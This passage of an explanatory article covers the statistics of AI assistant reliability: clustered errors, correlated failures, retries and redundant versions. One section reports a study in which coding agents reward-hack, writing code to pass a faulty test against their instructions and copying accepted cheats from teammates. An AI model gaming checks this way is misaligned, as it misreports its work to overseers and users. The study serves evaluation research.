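By the same formula, a testing budget is better spent on more users than on more replies per user. Doubling the replies per user from 10 to 20 raises the effective sample size only from 714 to 833, and further replies to the same 200 users can never raise it above 1,000. Doubling the number of users instead raises it to 1,429. If 250 customers accounted for all 10,000 of the phone company's clean conversations, 40 each, the same correlation would reduce the effective sample size to about 1,140, and the upper bound would be 26 failures in 10,000 instead of 3.

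### Clustered standard errors and hierarchical models

When a test does contain failures, statisticians can allow for links without choosing a value for ρ. They add up the failures for each user, compare each total with what the overall rate predicts, and calculate the standard error from those differences:

standard error = (1/n) × √[Σ (user's failures − m × overall rate)²]

Suppose 20 of the 2,000 replies fail, a rate of 1%. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.22 percentage points regardless of which users had the failures. The clustered standard error is 0.21 percentage points if 20 users have one failure each, but 0.70 if two users have ten each.

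This method needs many users, several of whom have failures. If only two users have failures, the standard error is unreliable, and with no failures the formula gives a standard error of zero. The method also requires records of which replies belong together. Zhao recommends recording the boundaries and order of conversations, when testers reset the assistant's memory, and identifiers for shared users and services, as far as privacy allows.

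A hierarchical model goes further by describing each level of the data separately. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, developed one for AI agents that attempt each of many tasks several times. The same mathematics applies to users and replies. Each user has their own failure probability, and these probabilities vary between users with variance τ². For M users with m replies each, the variance of the measured rate is

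[τ² + (average of q(1 − q))/m] / M

where q is a user's failure probability. The first term comes from differences between users, and the second from chance within each user's replies. Setting τ² equal to ρv turns this into the effective sample size formula, so ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between users.

Milletarì and Kundu point out that the uncertainty depends on which population the claim covers. With a 1% failure rate and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error for customers in general is 0.37 percentage points. If the company only wants the failure rate for the 200 customers in the test, differences between users no longer add uncertainty, and the standard error falls to 0.20 percentage points. More replies from these customers can make the second estimate as precise as the company likes, but they can't show how the assistant performs for customers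 who were not in the test.

### The same average with a different worst day

Clustering queries by user is convenient because a test can include hundreds of users. But some links connect every query in a deployment, and the whole test may then be a single cluster.

Two hypothetical services each handle a million conversations a day. The first has 1,000 scattered failures a year, or about three a day. The second has a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that causes 100,000 failures in one day, and otherwise never fails. Both average 1,000 failures a year. The first service's staff can correct each failure as it arises, and its yearly total will usually be close to 1,000. The second service will have no failures in an average of 99 years out of 100, but on the day of a faulty update, one conversation in ten will go wrong and the complaints will overwhelm its staff.

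Testing would easily detect the first problem, since a year of records would contain about 1,000 failures. It barely distinguishes the second service from a perfect one, because a service with the dangerous flaw still has a 99% chance of going a year without failures, compared with 100% for a service without it. An assessor who starts out thinking the flaw is as likely to be present as absent will still give it a 49.7% chance after a year without failures. It would take about 300 such years to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of failure is below 1%.

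The sample size for such an event is the number of occasions on which it could have started. If the service has released 40 updates without a serious fault, the upper bound is about 7% per update, however many conversations customers have had. Engineers can do more about the size of the event. If the service gives each update to only 1% of its users for the first day and catches the fault in that time, the same fault causes about 1,000 failures instead of 100,000.

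### The San Francisco power cut

A shared event can also cause failures in a system whose individual parts work well. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that crossing is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

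*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), submitted to the state regulator, reports that Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96% of these, the car eventually drove on without anyone retrieving it. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of the call time on hold.

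A summary of a later public hearing by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure matches the number of stoppages, which came to almost two per car. The count is also an imperfect measure of failure. Waymo told the regulator that without an expert review of each stoppage, nobody can be certain that the car needed remote help to proceed. SFMTA accepted that the disruption caused by the cars is hard to separate from that caused by the power cut.

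Waymo's procedure had worked during smaller outages, but these were poor evidence about a large one because delays grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. The company declined to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has for each car, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose its staff can answer 50 requests a minute. If 45 arrive each minute, hardly any cars wait. If 60 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after an hour 600 cars are waiting and the next request will take 12 minutes to answer. A third more requests therefore turns a short delay into one long enough to block a street. Repeatedly testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal this.

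According to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Waymo has since changed its procedure so that it can tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, and cars can then cross dark intersections without asking for help. This removes one shared bottleneck, but an error in the message would affect every car at once.

Bad weather can also cause many cars to fail at once. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after a storm left several cars unable to get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The following week it suspended rides across the Bay Area before more storms arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Such a pause limits the number of failures on the worst day but doesn't make any car more reliable.

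A fault can also start inside the service. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026).

### When the assessor doubts independence

An assessor may suspect that failures are linked without being able to measure the link. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked out what such an assessor can conclude from a clean test. Their model has two unknowns: x, the pfd, and λ, the probability that a failure on one demand is followed by a failure on the next. The chance of n clean demands in a row is

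(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1)

If λ equals x, a failure doesn't change the chance that the next demand fails, and the formula becomes (1 − x)^n. If λ is one half, failures come in runs that average two, and a clean test has to be about twice as long to support the same bound. If λ is 1, the system either passes every demand or fails every one, so the chance of a clean test is 1 − x however long the test is. A system with a pfd of one in 10,000 would then pass a test of any length with probability 0.9999.

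*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) describes a method in which the assessor states how likely it is that failures are positively linked, instead of choosing a value of λ. Conservative Bayesian inference then finds the worst case. In the paper's example, the assessor is 75% confident beforehand that the pfd is at most one in 100,000, and wants to show that it is below one in 10,000. The table applies the method to this example, with an illustrative 1% doubt about independence.

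| Clean demands | Confidence if certain of independence | Confidence with a 1% chance of positive links |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

The last column rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands should produce about ten failures in a million, so a million demands without a failure would be surprising even from a good system, unless something made every test pass together. Salako and Zhao suggest this could happen because the test inputs are all easy or because the grader is missing the failures. The longer the perfect record continues, the more plausible such an explanation becomes compared with the system merely being good.

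One objection is that the system may fail far less often than once in 100,000 demands, which would make a million demands without a failure unsurprising. Under this method, the assessor can count that possibility only with evidence for it. If the assessor could justify a 75% belief that the system has no faults, confidence would level off at about 98.7% instead of falling. Such a belief about a language model is hard to justify, so the phone company would do better to look for the harmful explanations directly, for example by checking that its grader catches known failures.

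Even a very small doubt about independence can matter. In one of the 2023 examples, 100,000 clean demands support a 99% upper bound of 4.7 in 100,000 if the assessor is certain of independence. With a 0.35% prior belief in positive links, the bound is one in ten, more than 2,000 times higher. This happens because the clean test counts against the good system but hardly at all against the fully linked one. The remaining doubt then exceeds the 1% that a 99% bound allows, so the bound has to be very loose. A belief in negative links, where one failure makes the next less likely, has almost no effect on the result of a clean test.

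The 2023 paper also found that a record with a few failures can eventually justify more confidence than a perfect one. Perfectly linked tests would all pass or all fail, so a single failure among many successes rules out perfect linkage. Suppose there are only three possibilities: a good system that fails once in 100,000 demands (prior probability 75%), a bad system that fails independently once in 10,000 (24%), and a bad system whose failures are perfectly linked (1%). After a million demands with ten scattered failures, the system is almost certainly good, because the independent bad one would have produced about 100 failures. After a million demands with no failures, the probability that the system is good is only 0.3%.

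The full worst-case method is stricter than this example. Once a failure rules out perfect links, the assessor must still allow for weaker ones, and the test has to run much longer before confidence recovers. Failures on consecutive demands require even more testing than isolated ones. If the assessor's belief in positive links is at least as strong as their belief that the system meets its goal, a few isolated failures leave the worst-case confidence at zero, however long the test runs.

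The model links each demand only to the one before. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that it cannot represent software updates or conditions that worsen at certain times, such as bad weather along a flight path. The model is useful for checking how much a conclusion depends on assuming that demands are independent, but it cannot predict the size of an event like the San Francisco stoppages.

### Agents that copy each other

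AI agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's output, so a mistake can spread among them without a shared bug or an outside event. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents from writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit the correct program or report the faulty test.

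When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Code that passed the visible tests was labelled accepted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

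When agents copy each other this much, tests of single agents predict the behavior of teams poorly. Suppose each agent in a team of 16 has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round. About 69% of teams would then have at least one agent that cheats. If 94% of the agents in those teams and 4% of the agents in the other teams cheat in the next round, the overall rate rises from 7% to about 66%. In most teams, either nearly all the agents or nearly none would cheat, so testing 1,600 agents in 100 teams would provide little more information than 100 independent observations.

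Catching the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled "accepted". Cheating also carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. Of the fresh agents who took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

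Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

Vaid's largest experiment shows why the number of agents can be a misleading sample size. It used 12 networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater, and every agent saw the code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the second, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though the networks were built in the same way. Although the experiment counted 9,167 agents, it has a sample of only two problems for studying which ones let cheating spread.

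## Repeated runs of the same task

Running one task many times, like giving thousands of agents the same two problems, reveals little about other tasks. But repeated runs do show whether a failure was bad luck or would happen every time, which a company needs to know before it relies on letting an assistant try again.

### Why one input gives different outputs

Most services draw each token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output.

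Repeated runs of the same task often produce different outputs, even when the model is set to always pick the most probable token. This happens because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server running a language model adds up long lists of numbers, in an order that can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests are in the same batch. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

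Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between repeated runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three open-weight models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, using two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools). They ran each combination ten times at its usual temperature and ten times at zero, for 60,000 runs in all. The best and worst of ten runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature zero did not narrow the spread, and with one scaffold it cut the score of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%. Two runs of a task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

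An agent's surroundings add more variation, since a web page may load slowly or a tool may return an error. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, made three small agents as deterministic as they could, with temperature zero and software whose numerical results do not depend on the batch. One agent, OpenCUA, still varied between runs. It solved 25.9% of tasks in a single run but only 18.0% in all three of three runs, and the two figures would have been equal if its results had not varied. The change made two of the agents more consistent and the third less consistent.

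*Claw-Eval* (2026) made calls to simulated services fail at random, up to 60% of the time. The share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three runs hardly changed, but the share they solved all three times fell sharply. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran 19 tasks ten times each and found that agents varied the details they gave to tools, such as search terms and dates, more than the sequence of tools they used. On a scale where 1 means identical, the details scored 0.69 and the sequences scored 0.87.

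### Two assistants with the same success rate

Let pᵢ be the probability that an assistant succeeds at task i in a single run. The average of pᵢ over all tasks is the success rate that most benchmarks report. Two other measures describe k runs of the same task:

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

pass^k = average of pᵢ^k

The first is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds, and the second is the chance that they all do. Both assume that runs are independent given pᵢ.

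Suppose an erratic assistant has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, while a predictable assistant always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and always fails the other 10%. Both have a success rate of 90%. But the erratic assistant's pass^8, the chance of answering a randomly chosen question correctly in all eight runs, is 0.9^8, or 43%, while the predictable assistant's is 90%. The difference matters when the same question is asked repeatedly, for example if eight customers ask about the same charge and expect the same answer. For eight different questions drawn at random, both assistants have a 43% chance of getting them all right.

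As with users and their replies, the total variation in single results has two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of pᵢ between tasks + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Here p̄ is the average of pᵢ, and the last term is the part due to chance within each task. The total is 0.09 for both assistants, but it comes entirely from chance within tasks for the erratic one and entirely from differences between tasks for the predictable one.

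Real assistants fall somewhere in between. Statisticians often describe the spread of pᵢ with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and the values spread out more when a + b is small. The average of pᵢ^k is then

[a/(a + b)] × [(a + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)]

Each factor is the chance that the next run succeeds if all earlier runs of the task did. The factors rise because every success makes it more likely that the task is easy. Replacing a with b in the numerators gives the chance that all k runs fail.

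| Spread of success probabilities (average always 90%) | Share of variation between tasks | All eight runs succeed | All three runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task at 90% | 0% | 43% | 0.1% |
| Beta, a = 90, b = 10 | 1% | 44% | 0.13% |
| Beta, a = 9, b = 1 | 9% | 53% | 0.45% |
| Beta, a = 0.9, b = 0.1 | 50% | 76% | 3.9% |
| 90% of tasks always succeed, 10% never | 100% | 90% | 10% |

Moving down the table, the assistant becomes more consistent and retries become less useful.

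### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

Nobody knows pᵢ, so testers have to estimate these measures from results. If a task succeeds c times in n runs, the standard estimate of its pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n, the estimates are

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

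Suppose a task succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten, and only one of them leaves out both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives 0.8^8, or 17%.

The standard estimate is correct on average, even though 2.2% is far below 17%, the right answer if the true success probability is 80%. The number of successes varies from one set of ten runs to the next, and the estimate is 0 for seven successes or fewer, 2.2% for eight, 20% for nine and 100% for ten. Weighted by how often each count occurs, these values average 17%, while the other method averages 29%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the other method is biased upwards because the kth power curves upwards, so a lucky count raises the estimate by more than an unlucky count lowers it.

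For a single task, the standard estimate of pass^8 from ten runs is almost useless because its standard error is about 30 percentage points. Averaging the estimates over 500 such tasks reduces the standard error to 1.3 points.

### When a retry helps

If a task fails by chance 10% of the time, three attempts reduce the chance of failing every time to 0.1%. If it always fails, three attempts change nothing. For a mixture of tasks, the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds after one failure is

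average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (1 − p̄)

The numerator is the chance that the first run fails and the second succeeds, which equals the within-task part of the variation. The ratio is 90% for the erratic assistant, 0% for the predictable one, and 45% for the beta distribution with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1.

Two runs per task are enough to estimate the chance that a retry succeeds after a failure. Suppose the phone company runs 200 tasks twice each, and 170 succeed both times, 10 fail both times and 20 succeed once. For 20 of the 40 failed runs, the other run of the same task succeeded, so a retry should succeed after about half of the failures.

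A retry also requires a way to detect the failure. Suppose the erratic assistant has a checker that catches 80% of its failures and never flags a correct answer. On the first attempt, 10% of answers are wrong and the checker misses a fifth of them, so 2% of customers get a wrong answer that is never retried. With up to three attempts, the final failure rate is 2.2%, compared with 0.1% for a perfect checker. Further attempts barely reduce the 2.2%.

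Failures can be hard to notice when an agent changes records. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and graded the final state of the database. Many failed runs ended normally after valid changes to the records, so checking the reply and tool calls would not reliably reveal the failure. They also restored the database before every run. A company repeating a real task would have to undo the first attempt, or a customer might get two refunds.

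Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested retries on OSWorld, a set of tasks that involve operating a computer. An agent using GPT-5, a model from 2025, succeeded in 57.6% of single runs. When the researchers told it that it had failed and allowed up to five retries, its success rate rose only to 64.5%. If every task had a 57.6% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the agent would have solved more than 99% of the tasks within six attempts.

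Rewriting the tasks to state exactly what counted as success helped more, and the agent then solved 68.1% without any retries. With retries and a simulated user who explained what was wrong, it solved 73.0%. Some of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from ambiguous tasks, where the agent chose a reasonable interpretation that the grader did not accept. But the rewritten instructions drew on the grading script, and the simulated user had information from the grader, so these gains are larger than a company could expect from ordinary clarifications.

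Some mistakes recur on almost every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, three attempts at each of 97 industrial data analysis tasks. In 18 of the tasks, a check shows that the data cannot support the planned analysis, and the agent should then change course. Only 6 of the 234 first attempts at these tasks did this correctly, and in 216 the agent calculated results that the check had ruled out. Eleven of the models did not get any of these tasks right on all three attempts.

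Retrying is a poor way to fix a fault this regular, and changing the instructions may work better. When Peng and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that a justified stop counted as finishing the task, it chose correctly in 79% of the cases where it should stop or change course, up from 23%. But it also stopped too often, and its accuracy in cases where it should continue fell from 82% to 67%.

### How consistent agents are

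The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time is large in all the studies that measured both. The figures for DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 come from Bjarnason and colleagues, those for GPT-5 from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, and those for Qwen3.8-27B from Li and colleagues.

| Model and type of task | Runs, k | Success in a single run | At least one success in k | Success in all k |
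|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, programming | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, programming | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5, operating a computer | 10 | about 58% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, business records | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

If every programming task were equally hard for Devstral-2, it would succeed five times out of five on only 10% of them. It actually did so on 49.1%, which implies that most of the variation in its results comes from differences between tasks. Qwen3.8-27B is much more erratic, since it can solve nearly nine in ten tasks but solves only one in ten on every run.

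Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and working with files. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

Their score for consistent outcomes is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all its runs have the same result and 0 if they split evenly. Since (2p̂ − 1)² equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), the score falls as the variation within tasks rises. Several readers pointed out that an early version of the paper used a faulty formula, which gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result. The corrected score is still slightly too high on average when there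 are few runs. A task with a true success rate of one half should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

### Whether reliability lags behind capability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall measure averages consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, reports that the pattern continued with newer models. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The team also found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggests this is because large models have more ways to approach a task.

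Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether they fail on a fixed set of tasks, which engineers can find and block, or on different tasks each time. One objection is that reliability will follow from capability, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that current agents are far from perfect.

The reply is sound, but the consistency score makes the trend hard to interpret, because an agent that keeps failing also counts as consistent. In the tracker, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes. An agent with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55, and the four most accurate agents, at 75% to 80%, score between 0.81 and 0.87. An agent that improves from rarely succeeding to succeeding half the time may therefore become less consistent. The average can be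 nearly flat over two years even if the top agents have recently made large gains.

Other studies found that stronger models are more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran two models three times each on problems that required finding a fault's root cause. The share of problems solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for the stronger model, but the share solved in some runs and not others was 7% or 8%, compared with 32% to 36% for the weaker model. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) also found that more accurate agents were more consistent, though in a small sample.

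Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues' *SWE Atlas* (2026) contains 284 software tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 38.0% of them in a single run and 28.9% in all three repeated runs, a drop of about a quarter. MiniMax M2.5, a weaker model using the same scaffold, fell from 15.2% to 6.0%, a drop of three fifths. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because cubing a smaller probability reduces it by a larger proportion.

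The business tasks are a better test, because several models had similar success rates over 20 runs per task. Li and colleagues report standard errors, which we can use to separate the two kinds of variation and calculate how often a new attempt should succeed after a failure.

| Model | Success in a single run | Share of variation within tasks | Chance that a fresh attempt succeeds after a failure |
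|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 18% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 43% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 43% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 15% | 9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 53% | 30% |

GPT-6 Astra is less accurate than GPT-5.4 on these tasks but much more consistent, so accuracy does not determine consistency. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5% of tasks and Kimi-K3 on 17.6%, though their single-run success rates differed by only nine percentage points. These results support the argument for measuring reliability separately from accuracy. They give weaker support to the idea that reliability has stalled, because two of the newest models vary far less between runs than the others, although GPT-5.6 Sol is no more consistent than GPT-5.4.

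The failures of these newer models are easier to study, but retrying is less likely to fix them. When GPT-6 Astra fails one of these tasks, another attempt will probably fail too, so the task's owner has to change the instructions, the tools or the model.

### More tasks or more runs

The variance formula for users and replies also applies to runs of tasks drawn at random from real use. For a fixed total number of runs, running each task once therefore gives the most precise estimate, if new tasks cost nothing. If an assistant has a 90% success rate, with half the variance within tasks and half between them, running 1,000 tasks once each gives a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, while running 100 tasks ten times each gives 2.2 points.

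New tasks do cost something, because people have to write them and check the answers. If preparing a task costs as much as R runs, the best number of runs per task is

n = √(R × W/B)

Here W is the average variance within tasks and B is the variance of pᵢ between tasks. If a new task costs as much as 20 runs and W equals B, the company should run each task four or five times. For a model as consistent as GPT-6 Astra on the business tasks, two runs per task are enough. A company that wants to estimate pass^8 with the standard estimator needs at least eight runs per task, even if this formula gives fewer.

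Results from repeated runs of one task are correlated, like replies to one user, so the company must calculate the uncertainty by counting each task as one independent observation. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5 points.

Extra runs are more valuable for comparing two versions of an assistant. If both versions attempt the same tasks, differences in difficulty largely cancel out, and the main source of error becomes random variation between runs of the same task. Bjarnason and colleagues often found that single-pass benchmark scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so an apparent improvement of two points could easily be luck. Ten passes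 for each version would reduce that standard deviation to about 0.7 points.

Extra runs also help when one known task is especially important, such as a payment job an agent performs every night. By the rule of three, 300 independent runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the job fails less than 1% of the time under the tested conditions.

But repeated runs cannot reveal failures on conversations that aren't in the test. Suppose the phone company replays 500 conversations 20 times each and sees no failures. These 10,000 clean runs support an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate for those 500 conversations. Some other conversations might always fail. The test had only 500 chances to pick one, so they could make up as much as 0.6% of use, or 12,000 failures a year. Running 10,000 different conversations once each would reduce that limit to 600 failures a year.

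## Why independently built systems fail on the same inputs

If a second attempt by the same model would probably fail too, a company can ask a different system. Suppose the phone company buys a second assistant from another supplier, and each assistant gives a wrong answer in one conversation in 1,000. A program compares the two answers and calls in a human whenever they differ. If the assistants fail independently, both will be wrong in only one conversation in a million. Over the company's two million conversations a year, that is two conversations, compared with 2,000 for one assistant.

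### N-version programming

A spare copy of a program has the same faults as the original, so in N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed, separate teams write their own programs from one specification. All the programs run on every input, and the system uses the majority's answer. If three versions each fail with probability p, and they fail independently, the vote fails with probability

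3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers the three ways exactly two versions can fail, and p³ is the chance that all three fail. If p is one in 1,000, the vote fails about three times in a million. Two versions are enough for a reactor because either can shut it down, so the protection fails only when both versions fail.

Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether the method is worthwhile. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used separately written software in the flight controls of several airliners, although their certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777. Keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch mistakes in the requirements.

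### Difficulty and joint failure

The weak point is the assumption that the systems fail independently, which an experiment by Knight and Leveson contradicted in 1986. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already explained why even teams that never communicate should expect their programs to fail on some of the same inputs.

They imagine all the programs that teams might have written for a job. The difficulty function, θ(x), is the share of these programs that fail on input x. Writing one version amounts to drawing a program at random from this population, so it fails on x with probability θ(x). If two teams work separately, their draws are independent, and both versions fail on x with probability θ(x)². The last step is to average over the inputs that arrive in real use:

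chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is how often two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, so on average two versions fail together at least that often. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, meaning that half of all possible versions fail on each of them, and no version fails on the rest. One version then fails 1% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together 0.01% of the time. But both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.5% of all inputs, which is fifty times as often. If one version fails, the input must be hard, so the other has a 50% chance of failing too.

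The average failure rate of a single version does not reveal how much a second or third will help, as these populations show.

| Difficulty of the inputs | One version fails | Two versions both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 1% of versions | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10% of inputs defeat 10% of versions | 1% | 0.10% | 0.28% |
| 2% of inputs defeat 50% of versions | 1% | 0.50% | 1.00% |
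| 1.25% of inputs defeat 80% of versions | 1% | 0.80% | 1.12% |
| 1% of inputs defeat every version | 1% | 1.00% | 1.00% |

In the fourth row, voting makes the system worse, because the majority is usually wrong on the hard inputs. Adding more versions would bring the failure rate closer to 1.25%. Eckhardt and Lee show that a majority vote is at least as good as a single version, on average, if no input makes more than half of the population of versions fail.

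Even when voting works, it can take many more versions than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, almost 99% of inputs cause no failures in any version, no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail, and a single version fails twice in 10,000 demands. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen because some inputs are harder than others.

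A second version is still useful, since it halves the failure rate in the 2% example. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes reporting the gain from voting as a share of the gain expected if failures were independent. A similar calculation for the pair in the example gives about 50%.

These results are averages over all the pairs that teams might have written. A particular pair may share all of their failing inputs or none. Nobody can calculate θ for a new product, because that would take many separately built versions. The phone company therefore has to test its two assistants together. By the rule of three, it needs about three million conversations without a joint failure to support a claim that both assistants fail together in no more than one conversation in a million.

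A smaller test can at least show that such a claim is too optimistic. Suppose both assistants fail, as in the earlier example, in 0.2% of conversations about refunds (60% of use), 1% about higher bills (30%) and 4% about charges abroad (10%), or 0.82% overall. Multiplying the overall rates gives 0.7 expected joint failures in 10,000 conversations, but multiplying within each subject and then averaging gives 1.9. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a regulator accept no claimed joint failure rate lower than one calculated the second way. The true rate is probably higher, since some questions within each subject are harder than others.

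### Different methods of development

The teams in Eckhardt and Lee's model all work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing routines. Methods A and B then have separate difficulty functions, and the variance becomes a covariance:

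chance that both fail = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. If they tend to be easier for B, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than independence predicts.

Two programs built by different methods fail together as rarely as independence predicts only if the methods have almost no hard inputs in common. Suppose that for each of two methods, A and B, 2% of inputs are hard. Half of the method's programs fail on each hard input, and none fail on any other input. If a tenth of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, a program from A and a program from B both fail on 0.05% of inputs, five times the 0.01% expected under independence. The rate falls to 0.01% when the overlap is 2%, because an input that is hard for A is then no more likely than any other to be hard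 for B. For the rate to fall below 0.01%, inputs that are hard for A would have to be less likely than others to be hard for B.

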